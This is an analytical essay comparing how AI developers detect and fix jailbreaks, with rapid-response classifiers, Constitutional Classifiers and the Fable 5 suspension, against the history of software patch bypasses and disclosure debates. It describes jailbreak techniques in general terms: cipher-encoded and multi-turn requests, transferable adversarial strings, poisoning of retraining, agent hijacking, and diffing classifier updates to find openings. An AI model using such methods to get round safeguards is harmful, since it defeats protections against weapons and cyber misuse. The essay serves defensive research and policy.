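The tests before the release had mostly looked good. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company went ahead. The small-group trial was a kind of staged rollout, and it failed because it measured whether people liked the answers. CrowdStrike similarly never tested the kind of rule that caused the crash.

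OpenAI rolled back quickly because it still had the old version and knew that it behaved acceptably. Rolling back isn't much use against most jailbreaks, which usually work on the old version too, so the developer has to make a new fix.

### Noticing a jailbreak

Anthropic's 2025 report lists several ways the company learns of jailbreaks. It runs monitoring classifiers on conversations after they have finished, when there is time for a slower, more accurate check. It pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets. It employs red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful questions in a field. According to the report, this takes a skilled person about 50 hours, so the top reward comes to about $520 an hour. The rewards programme is permanent, and its members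 can submit reports at any time.

Critics think such channels are still too weak. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that developers can't find enough flaws without outside researchers. It cites tests by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A rewards programme for members also doesn't help someone who finds a jailbreak by chance and doesn't know whom to tell.

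Privacy can also slow this step. Some business customers have agreements that the developer won't keep their conversations, so it can't search them later for signs of a new jailbreak. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a planned system that stores the data in a cloud the customer controls and is meant to detect misuse there. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data storage.

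In May 2025 Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This forecast depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. For it to hold, jailbreaks that last one day can appear no more than once every five to ten days, and those that last five days no more than once every 25 to 50 days.

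Skilled testers can find jailbreaks much faster than that. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of testing. The institute's specialist testers told OpenAI about it. A criminal who found the same method would keep quiet, and Anthropic's forecast doesn't count secret jailbreaks.

### From a few examples to a thousand

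Researchers had tried for years to build defences that would stop every jailbreak, but others had often broken them in public within hours. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and train against each one soon after it appears. They built a benchmark, or standard test, to measure how well this works when a developer has seen only a few examples of each jailbreak.

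The benchmark uses six known kinds of attack. One hides a request in a code, and another builds up to the request over several messages. The defence first gets a few examples of successful attacks of each kind. The researchers then test it on new attacks of the same kinds and on new variations, such as requests in Morse code when the examples used other codes. They also count how many ordinary requests it refuses from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

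A classifier that trains on one example may learn only to recognise that example. The researchers therefore had a language model summarise how each observed attack worked and write new ones in the same style for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each kind of attack. They call this proliferation, and all five of the techniques they compared make use of it:

- **Regex:** a language model writes text patterns that match the attacks, and a filter blocks any prompt that fits one.
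- **Guard fine-tuning:** the developer retrains a classifier on the attacks, their variants and harmless prompts.
- **Embedding:** software turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical classifier sorts the lists.
- **Guard few-shot:** the classifier gets the five most similar known attacks alongside each prompt it has to judge.
- **Defense prompt:** the system adds a sentence or two to the end of every user's prompt to neutralise an attack.

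Guard fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate of attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered ones by a factor of more than 15, averaged over three models. The text patterns did nearly as well on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones. Without the variants, 12% of all the attacks still got past the retrained classifier, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

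The researchers chose the altered attacks themselves. A determined attacker can keep changing an attack until it gets past the new classifier, so a factor of 15 is probably too optimistic in that case. Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they warn that a rapid response comes too late if a single answer is enough to do serious harm. Rapid response suits projects in which a person needs help for weeks.

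Anthropic relied on the same argument when it introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025. These protections are for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic assumes that such people would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Its report cites Peng and colleagues, whose experiment the company repeated on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. Anthropic sorted the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variants of the first half, and tested it on the second half. The success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, a factor of about 20.

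This is better evidence than the benchmark, because people wrote the later attacks without knowing what the defence would learn from the earlier ones. But these people were attacking the old classifier and had no chance to adapt to the new one. *Rapid Poison*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, shows that attackers can also poison the retraining process.

### 100,000 harmless requests a day

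False positives are the main reason for a developer not to deploy each new classifier immediately, even with an automatic process that takes under an hour. If a service handles 100 million harmless requests a day and its classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it blocks 100,000 of them every day. If people also send 100 harmful requests a day and the classifier catches 95, fewer than one in 1,000 blocked requests is harmful.

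Small tests can't reliably measure a low error rate. A classifier that blocks 0.1% of harmless requests has a 37% chance of blocking none at all in a test of 1,000. In a test of 100,000 it would block about 100, and the developer could see whether a new version was better or worse. The test requests must also resemble what people really ask, or the result will be wrong however many there are.

A safeguard's average performance can hide a big problem for a small group of users. In Anthropic's ASL-3 experiment, the retrained classifier blocked 21.5% of a set of difficult but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%. Most users would not notice the increase, but a biology student might. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably correct this, but that would require another round of generating data, training and testing.

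### What the classifiers cost

The classifiers in the ASL-3 protections use the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Training starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what is and isn't allowed. For example, the rules allow explaining school chemistry but not helping someone buy restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of example prompts and answers, both allowed and forbidden. Other software translates or rewords them or adds known jailbreak styles, and the classifier trains on the results. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and repeats the process.

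In a trial of an early version, 405 people spent more than 3,000 hours on attacks without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused far too many ordinary requests. A later version stopped over 95% of a set of test attacks, while the model alone stopped 14%. It raised the share of real requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. At 100 million requests a day, that would mean 380,000 more refusals daily.

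Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both drawbacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The 2025 design judged prompts and answers separately, and red-teamers had found ways to exploit this. The team first replaced the two classifiers with one that judges each answer together with its prompt. This made the system safer but increased the computation needed by half. They then added a first check that takes little computation, so that the classifier handles only suspicious exchanges. In the final design, this check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model has already calculated while writing its answer.

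| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. However, their version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement must come from something other than the new design, such as a different threshold or different users. The final design refuses slightly more than the two before it. The reduction in computing is much clearer. The probe passes only about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the whole system uses about a fortieth as much computing as the single classifier that judged every exchange.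 The final design also held up best against red-teamers, who found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours and no universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues got the 0.05% figure by running the new system in the background on a month of real traffic. Test sets had given only a rough estimate of the refusal rate in real use. The team had set the first two designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but in real use one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. An urgent fix can't wait for a month-long trial, so the developer has to release it with less certainty about false positives and correct it later.

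Probes may add a step to future updates because each one depends on the internal calculations of a single model, whereas a separate classifier can guard several. A developer that retrains the model would have to check the probe again and perhaps train a new probe.

### Fable 5's 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

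A failure of the safeguards therefore led to the suspension, although the direct cause was a legal order. During those 18 days, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It does not say when the classifier was ready. In the same period, the company also reviewed the evidence with Amazon and officials, and government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. The retraining thus took at most 18 days and probably needed far fewer.

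Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in reaching this conclusion. If Anthropic is right, the new classifier added little safety while blocking more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer, but a weaker one.

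Narrowing a classifier seems to take longer than widening it. Fable 5 started out with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules to allow harmless uses, asked experts for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. The update of 7 August cut the biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. In September, the safeguards for Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because Anthropic had changed its policy to let the model look for vulnerabilities.

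A developer in a hurry can therefore block too much on the first day and spend the following weeks letting harmless requests back in, which is reasonable if the danger is serious. PaperCut's advice to cut servers off from the internet until a patch was ready was similar. Both measures block legitimate users along with attackers.

### Times from report to fix

Google publishes how long Chrome's fixes take to reach users, but no AI developer or public institute appears to publish comparable figures for jailbreak fixes. The closest available evidence is a single case in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In July 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An outsider who combined these flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent could take over the session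 about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. They were partly ordinary software flaws, so the case is weak evidence of how long it takes to retrain a classifier.

The same account describes months of work with UK AISI on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute sent in more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week to discuss fixes before the next round of tests. Some reports led to product changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and some to further training of the classifiers. OpenAI doesn't say how long any of these changes took.

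Outsiders can't easily work out how long safeguard changes take. A software patch usually comes with a dated advisory and a CVE number, but a developer can change a hosted model without telling anyone. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't actively announced the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that gave people developing advanced language models less useful answers without notifying them. Two days later, after an outcry, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

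Since the suspension, Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic may raise the rating if it does not foresee a fix. For the most severe class, it says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports day and night. It has not committed to a deadline for finishing this work, whereas CISA's directive gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous software flaws.

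## Fixes that leave the weakness in place

A quick fix helps only if it removes the flaw, and many patches leave attackers a way back in. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, studied 24 zero-days that attackers used in 2020. Six were variants, closely resembling flaws that were already public. Some attackers needed to change only a line or two of code to get a working exploit again. Stone (2022) and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) repeated the count.

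| Period | Zero-days found in use | Variants of earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

Eight of the 17 variants in 2022 resembled zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021, so the vendors had already dealt with attacks on nearly the same flaws.

The rise from 25% to 41% is weak evidence that patches got worse. With so few flaws, the difference could be chance. Google also suggests that defenders may have become better at recognising variants. The definition of a variant is also loose. One of the six from 2020 was in Apple's copy of some old Adobe font code, and resembled a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in its own copy five years earlier. Stone doubts that attackers ever used another of the six, a Firefox flaw.

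### Routes left open

Stone calls a patch complete only if it is correct and comprehensive. A correct patch stops every way of exploiting the flaw, and a comprehensive one also fixes the same mistake everywhere else it appears. Vendors often block only the method used in the proof-of-concept exploit.

FreeType, a library that Chrome uses to draw text, shows how a fix can block one route to a weakness and leave another open. In 2014 a Project Zero researcher reported that a very large image inside a font could overflow the program's memory. FreeType's developers added a check that rejected large images. But in the version that attackers exploited in 2020, the program shortened the width and height to 16 bits before checking them. A 16-bit number can't go above 65,535, so a width of 65,546 became 10 and passed. The program then set aside memory for the small image and read in the large one.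 The developers fixed this by checking the width and height before shortening them.

Internet Explorer's old script engine failed to track certain variables, so it could free memory that a script was still using. The same mistake appeared in several places, and Microsoft corrected it in one place at a time. Between December 2018 and January 2020, defenders caught one attacker exploiting four of these flaws, using the same method each time. One of the patches didn't stop the proof of concept for the flaw it was meant to fix.

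Later changes can also undo a complete fix. In another post, Stone (2022) describes a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. WebKit's developers fully patched the flaw in 2013, but a change in 2016 brought it back, and attackers used it in 2022.

Looking for variants takes time, and Stone acknowledges that it can conflict with protecting users quickly. The 30-day disclosure deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic have announced could make this conflict worse, because a vendor in a hurry will be tempted to fix only the reported case.

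### SharePoint, July 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's program for sharing documents, and many organisations run it on their own servers. At a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, a researcher from the Vietnamese telecoms firm Viettel won $100,000 for a SharePoint attack that the researcher named ToolShell (Pearson, 2025, *Microsoft knew of SharePoint security flaw but failed to effectively patch it*). The attack combined two flaws to take over a server without logging in.

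| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | Earliest attempted attacks in Microsoft's records |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases patches on Patch Tuesday |
| 17 July, 12:51 UTC | A small attack, probably a test |
| 18 July, 18:06 UTC | Mass attack begins |
| 19 July | Second wave; Microsoft warns customers |
| 20 July | Microsoft starts releasing emergency updates |
| 21 July | Emergency update for SharePoint 2016; more waves |

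Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) gives the dates of the waves, and Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the date of the first attempts. The revision history of Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) shows that owners of SharePoint 2016 waited a day longer than others for their emergency update.

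Kaspersky's *ToolShell* explains why the patches of 8 July fell short. To stop attackers from skipping the login, Microsoft had blocked one page address in one situation. Kaspersky's researchers got past the block by adding a single character to the request. For the other flaw, which let attackers run their own code, Microsoft had only marked one component as unsafe. That change took effect only if an administrator ran a separate configuration tool, a step that Microsoft's security guidance for the flaw didn't mention.

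Microsoft's emergency updates went further. They replaced the one blocked address with a list of about a dozen allowed ones and repaired the faulty check that had let the attackers' code through. Kaspersky found that the half of the attack that exploited this check was almost identical to an attack on a flaw Microsoft had patched in 2020, so the mistake had remained for five years after an earlier fix.

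By 23 July, Eye Security had found 396 compromised systems at at least 145 organisations in 41 countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally*. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) mentions reports of break-ins at US federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies.

It is less clear whether the attackers needed the gap in the patches. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to Pearson that the original fix hadn't worked, and the security firm Sophos said that attackers' exploits "appear to bypass these patches". Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative said the patches "were almost immediately bypassed". But Eye Security, which had first called the attack a zero-day, corrected itself on 29 July. It now thinks the July waves of attacks used the original flaws against servers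 without the 8 July patches. heise online's *Gaps in Microsoft SharePoint* objects that Microsoft never said only unpatched servers were compromised, so some attackers may already have been using altered requests to bypass the patches.

Kaspersky's work slightly supports Eye Security's account. Its researchers studied a request said to come from the attacks and had to change it to get past the patch. But one request can't show what every attacker did.

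Microsoft gives selected security firms details of its fixes two weeks before Patch Tuesday. Childs also suspects that somebody leaked those details, which would explain the attempts on 7 July, a day before the patches, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. The timing fits, but attackers could also have found the flaws independently.

Owners also had to replace the cryptographic keys that a SharePoint server uses to recognise genuine data. The attackers had stolen these keys, and anyone holding them could get back into a fully patched server.

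### Worse than a late patch

An incomplete patch can do more harm than a late one if attackers don't yet know about the flaw. Suppose a vendor can ship a partial fix today or a complete one in 12 days, the time between Microsoft's two SharePoint releases. If it ships the partial fix, attackers compare the patched and unpatched versions and by day 2 have found both the flaw and a way around the fix. All machines, even those patched immediately, are then open to attack for the ten days before the complete fix ships, and remain so until their owners install it.

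| Owners | Complete patch on day 12 | Partial patch now, complete patch on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Update as fast as Chrome did in 2009 | 6 days of exposure | 16 days |
| Update at Verizon's median pace | 62 days | 72 days |

These figures use the earlier exposure model and assume that attacks on the complete patch begin the day it ships. Owners who patch fastest lose the most in proportion, because patching quickly can't protect them during those ten days. They may also drop other precautions too early, for example by reconnecting a server they had taken offline until a patch arrived.

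Releasing a narrow fix makes more sense if attackers already have an exploit, because the fix stops that exploit until they alter it. If Eye Security is right, the 8 July patches protected owners who installed them, and holding the patches back until 20 July would have left those owners open to the mass attack.

### A boundary instead of a missing check

Engineers can often state exactly what a patch has to prevent. In the name-badge program, no name of more than 20 letters may reach the step that copies it. Engineers can test names of 20 and 21 letters, or they can search for any input that breaks the rule with a solver, which Brumley and colleagues used for attacks. If the solver shows that none exists, the engineers have a proof, but it covers only the rule they wrote down. FreeType's developers could have proved that no number above the limit passed their check and still missed that the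 program had shortened the number before checking it.

An AI developer can't write such a rule for harmful requests. People can word the same request in endless ways, and the same words can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Microsoft could list the allowed SharePoint pages because there were only about a dozen, but there are too many harmless questions to list. A classifier instead learns from examples to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and retraining moves the boundary between them. In Anthropic's retraining experiment, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 189 on average to succeed, instead of nine. But real attackers learn from their failures, and they can reuse a successful attack until the developer notices.

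By Stone's definition, every classifier update is an incomplete patch. The comparison with software is a little unfair, though, because fixing one buffer overflow in Firefox doesn't prevent the next one either, and a large program may contain thousands of places where a programmer could make that mistake. The difference is that software developers can rule out some whole classes of flaw, for example by rewriting code in Rust. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to block an entire subject, as Anthropic almost did with biology when it launched Fable 5, but that also blocks students and doctors.

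### Hours of expert work

Even if updates can't block the whole class of attacks, they may still make jailbreaking too difficult for most people. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of its classifiers. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's account, they sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and the company paid the winners $55,000 in total.

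The 3,700 hours include the time of everyone who failed, so they don't measure how long a skilled person needs. A week-long challenge also can't show whether later updates made the system harder to break.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

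The increase doesn't extend to every model or every kind of request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a jailbreak takes about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others. The speaker attributes the gains to companies deliberately investing in blocking some kinds of misuse, and other requests are still much easier to get through. An attacker who can use any model will choose one that takes 30 minutes to jailbreak.

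UK AISI reported six hours for GPT-5.5 in 2026, in the same range as the "several hours" it reported before. The figures show no sign of another 40-fold rise, but they don't prove that progress has stopped, because the models and testing conditions may differ. At the hourly rate implied by Anthropic's top reward for a universal jailbreak, six hours of work would cost only about $3,100, though few people have the skill to do it.

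### Hardening or an open class

Google counted 26 browser zero-days in 2021 and 15 in 2022, and attributes the drop partly to new defences that made flaws harder to exploit. An optimist could argue that AI safeguards are at an early stage of the same process, and that enough rounds of repair will make attacks too difficult for most attackers.

The browser record supports a narrower claim, because the defences that Google credits, such as a separate memory area for Chrome's JavaScript engine, made many flaws less useful at once instead of patching them one by one. Attackers also moved to other parts of the phone, using exploits that don't need the victim to click anything. Google warns that a lower count of attacks can simply mean defenders caught fewer of them. The 40-fold rise for AI models may likewise come more from new layers of defence than from retraining against one jailbreak after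 another, but UK AISI's comparison doesn't separate the two.

A pessimist would point out that the success rate of attacks has never reached zero, and that an attacker needs only one method that works. The time needed to find one is a barrier only while human experts have to do the work. Models can already write exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine despite years of hardening, and a model that searches for jailbreaks could replace six hours of scarce expert work with paid computing time.

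If the optimist is right, the same testers should need longer to break a system after each update, and eventually they should run out of time on the best-defended systems without finding a universal jailbreak. Misuse should shift towards weaker services and downloaded weights, as attacks shifted away from browsers. If the pessimist is right, testers will go on breaking every new system, often with variants of methods developers thought they had blocked, and breaking a system will take fewer hours once attackers automate the search.

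So far, the effort needed to break AI safeguards has risen and every system has still failed, as both views predict. Testing one system before and after each update, with the same team and time limit, would distinguish between the views better than comparing different models. A yearly count of how many new jailbreaks are variants of old ones, like Stone's count for zero-days, would too.

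## Whether publishing a defence reveals the weakness

Counting how many new jailbreaks are variants of old ones would require developers to describe what they have fixed, and those descriptions may also help attackers. People have argued for decades about whether disclosing software flaws helps attackers or defenders more, and a few have tried to measure it.

### When secrecy works

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works. Only the key, a short secret that its users can easily replace, has to stay hidden. Computer security specialists adopted this idea. They warn against "security by obscurity", a defence that fails once attackers learn its design. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) calls the opposite approach "security by transparency" and notes that much of it is folklore,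 with few written records.

A refusal classifier has no equivalent of a cryptographic key. The developer keeps the classifier's weights secret, but an attacker can find a wording that gets past it without knowing them. Kerckhoffs's principle implies that a good classifier should still work when its design is public, but the principle doesn't cover how much a developer should publish before their classifier meets that standard.

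The law professor Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain why programmers distrust secrecy while armies depend on it. His model sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

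Secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden tripwire at an army base may stop an intruder who never gets a second try, but someone attacking a computer game can try thousands of times at home. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) lists how often attackers can repeat an attack, what they learn from each try, and whether they tell each other as the factors that affect how well secrecy works.

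Swire's factors give different answers for a software patch and a classifier on a developer's own servers.

| | Software patch | Hosted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tries | Unlimited and private, on the attacker's own copy | Many, but the developer can record them and ban the account |
| What a try reveals | Everything the program did | Usually just whether the request got through |
| Sharing | One exploit may work on many machines for years | One jailbreak may work for many users until the developer notices |
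| Defenders who need the details | Machine owners, other vendors, makers of firewalls | Other AI developers and outside testers |

A patch belongs in the information-sharing square because attackers and defenders both gain a lot from its details. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many outside users, no way to reach only the friendly ones and nobody who can order them to install a fix. Windows fits this description well. A hosted classifier is closer to the military square because one company controls the defence and can change it for everyone.

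In 2004, the security specialist Dave Aitel objected to Swire's distinction on the Full Disclosure mailing list, arguing that attackers can run any program as often as they like. Swire replied that they may not be able to when the program runs on somebody else's system. That was unusual then, but most people now use AI models this way. Still, opening another account is much easier than getting into an army base a second time, so secrecy protects a chatbot less well than the comparison suggests.

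### The case against looking for flaws

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether publishing a flaw prevents more break-ins than it causes. Suppose a researcher is the first person to find it. Call the cost of break-ins after publication C_pub. If an attacker finds the flaw first, a small group can use it secretly for a while, which adds a further cost, C_priv. Let p be the chance that an attacker will find the flaw independently if the researcher says nothing. Publishing reduces the expected cost only if

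p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, disclosure passes the test only if p, the chance that someone else rediscovers the flaw, is above 80%. Rescorla made the test easier to pass by assuming that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker.

To estimate p, he looked at how quickly people were using up the supply of flaws. If a program has few flaws, two people are likely to find the same one, and new discoveries should become rarer over time. He used data from ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to examine four systems in detail, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws and Solaris 2.5.1 with 106. None showed a statistically significant fall in the rate of discovery. The rate did fall when he pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs. This sample was biased towards showing a decline, but it still implied that finding half the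 flaws would take about two and a half years.

Rescorla also considered the case in which attackers eventually find every flaw. Publication would still bring some of the damage forward, and most people would rather suffer a loss later than now. With a discount rate of 3% a year, secret attacks would have to add at least 12% to the total damage to justify publishing immediately. He thought this unlikely, because administrators would notice the attacks and word would leak, perhaps within a month. But Mandiant found intruders on network devices after nearly 400 days, which suggests that some secret attacks last much longer.

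Readers objected as soon as the paper came out. On a mailing list, one pointed out that a worm using an unknown flaw could do far more damage than a few people attacking by hand, since nobody would have a patch or even know what to switch off. Another said that, in his experience, people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla answered that the rate of rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

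For *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) went through Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 and contacted the people they credited. Among 182 flaws with a credited finder, he found 14 (7.7%) that two or three people had reported independently. The true rate of rediscovery is probably higher, because the count covers only the time Microsoft spent preparing each patch and only people who reported what they found.

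Under Rescorla's formula, a rediscovery rate of 7.7% justifies disclosure only if secret attacks do at least about 12 times as much damage as public ones. But attackers can keep searching after the few months that this rate covers. If 7.7% of flaws are rediscovered every three months, about 62% are rediscovered within three years, and disclosure is justified if secret attacks do at least about 0.6 times as much damage as public ones. The three-month period is a guess based on Ozment's remark that most patches took less time than that, and the calculation keeps Rescorla's assumption that every rediscoverer is an attacker.

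Ozment also studied 39 flaws in the operating system OpenBSD 2.2, using cleaner data than ICAT's. Two of his statistical models fitted well and suggested that undiscovered flaws were running out. A larger study in 2006 confirmed the decline but found that it began later and was slower. Neither side had enough data to settle the question for software in general.

Rescorla's argument has probably become weaker since then. Ozment's first explanation for rediscovery was that people use similar tools, and many people now search for flaws with the same few AI models. Automatic updates also reduce C_pub, which Rescorla said would make disclosure more attractive. But attackers now build exploits from patches within hours, which raises C_pub for everyone who installs the patches late.

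### Honeypots before and after disclosure

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attacks directly, using recorded traffic from 14 honeypots. The recordings covered nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They chose 328 flaws at random and matched the traffic to known attack patterns for each one. Because they had the recordings, they could also count attacks on flaws that were still secret when the traffic was recorded.

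The researchers compared how attacks changed from one period to the next for secret, published and patched flaws. Publishing a flaw without a patch was associated with 0.74 more attacks per machine per day. Patching a secret flaw was associated with 0.25 more, although that increase could be due to chance. Patching a flaw that was already public was associated with 0.48 fewer.

These averages are fragile, partly because only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. Almost all of the 0.74 comes from the first three of eight comparisons, each with a standard error of about 2, and the other five average roughly zero. The study's other methods also give conflicting results for patching a known flaw. One regression links it to 0.17 more attacks a day, while another implies about 31 fewer, which is implausible because the average machine saw less than one attack a day on any of these flaws.

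A simpler comparison fits better with later experience. Among the flaws that attackers used, the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, and 16 days after if a patch came with the announcement. Arora and colleagues took this as a sign that patches give attackers new information. But vendors may first patch the flaws that are most attractive to attackers, which could explain part of the difference.

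*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more targets. The total number of attacks stayed about the same, so more of them came early, when fewer owners had patched.

Disclosure can also make vendors release patches faster, an effect that disclosure deadlines rely on. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT and the website SecurityFocus and found that publishing a flaw raised the chance of a patch on any given day by nearly two and a half times.

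Publication could put the same pressure on an AI developer. But it would not prompt users to install anything, so it would lack one of the main benefits of publishing a software flaw.

### What a changed safeguard shows

In a footnote, Rescorla conceded that looking for flaws might be worthwhile if vendors could fix them without disclosing them. He doubted this was practical, because attackers could study the patched program. Undisclosed fixes are much closer to being possible with hosted AI models.

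Patch diffing requires the old version, the new version and targets that still run the old one. An attacker outside the company has neither version of a hosted classifier, and the old one is usually no longer in use after the update. The attacker can only send requests and see how the answers change.

An attacker can compare a model's answers before and after an update only if they asked the questions before it. Suppose an attacker repeats the same 10,000 requests every day, and an update changes the responses to 0.1% of them. Those ten changes may show which subject or style of request the developer was worried about. The newly blocked requests no longer work on that service, but the attacker has learned where to look for a variant. That is useful, though less useful than a working exploit for many unpatched machines.

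Unlike a normal software patch, which is only meant to close holes, an update that loosens a safeguard can reveal openings that still work. When Anthropic let Fable 5 answer more biology questions in August 2026, anyone could find newly allowed requests by comparing answers from before and after the update. Most of these requests were harmless and had been allowed deliberately. But if the developer had allowed something dangerous by mistake, the same comparison would have helped attackers find it while it still worked.

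The argument also fails for safeguards that people download. Meta, for example, has released several versions of its Llama Guard classifier. An attacker can run the old and new versions on the same requests and find those they classify differently. A company that hasn't updated is open to whatever only the new version blocks, like the office desktop with its old photo viewer.

### Jailbreaks on other companies' models

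A jailbreak that no longer works on one service may still work on another. The first developer's fix is then like a change to Chromium's source code that other browsers haven't adopted yet. The other service may stay vulnerable for weeks, and old downloaded copies of a model may stay vulnerable indefinitely.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used a computer search to develop attacks on downloadable models, then tried them on hosted models they had no inside access to. The attacks succeeded about 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tried attacks of this kind on 13 downloadable models. The attacks transferred inconsistently and rarely worked on models trained on people's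 preferences between answers.

Both studies used strings of text that a computer had tuned to particular models. A general technique, such as building up to a harmful request over several messages, probably transfers better because the attacker can reword it for each target. The studies also tested models that are now several generations old, and their attacks targeted the models' own refusal training, whereas leading developers now add separate classifiers. The results therefore support the claim that attacks transfer, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens today.

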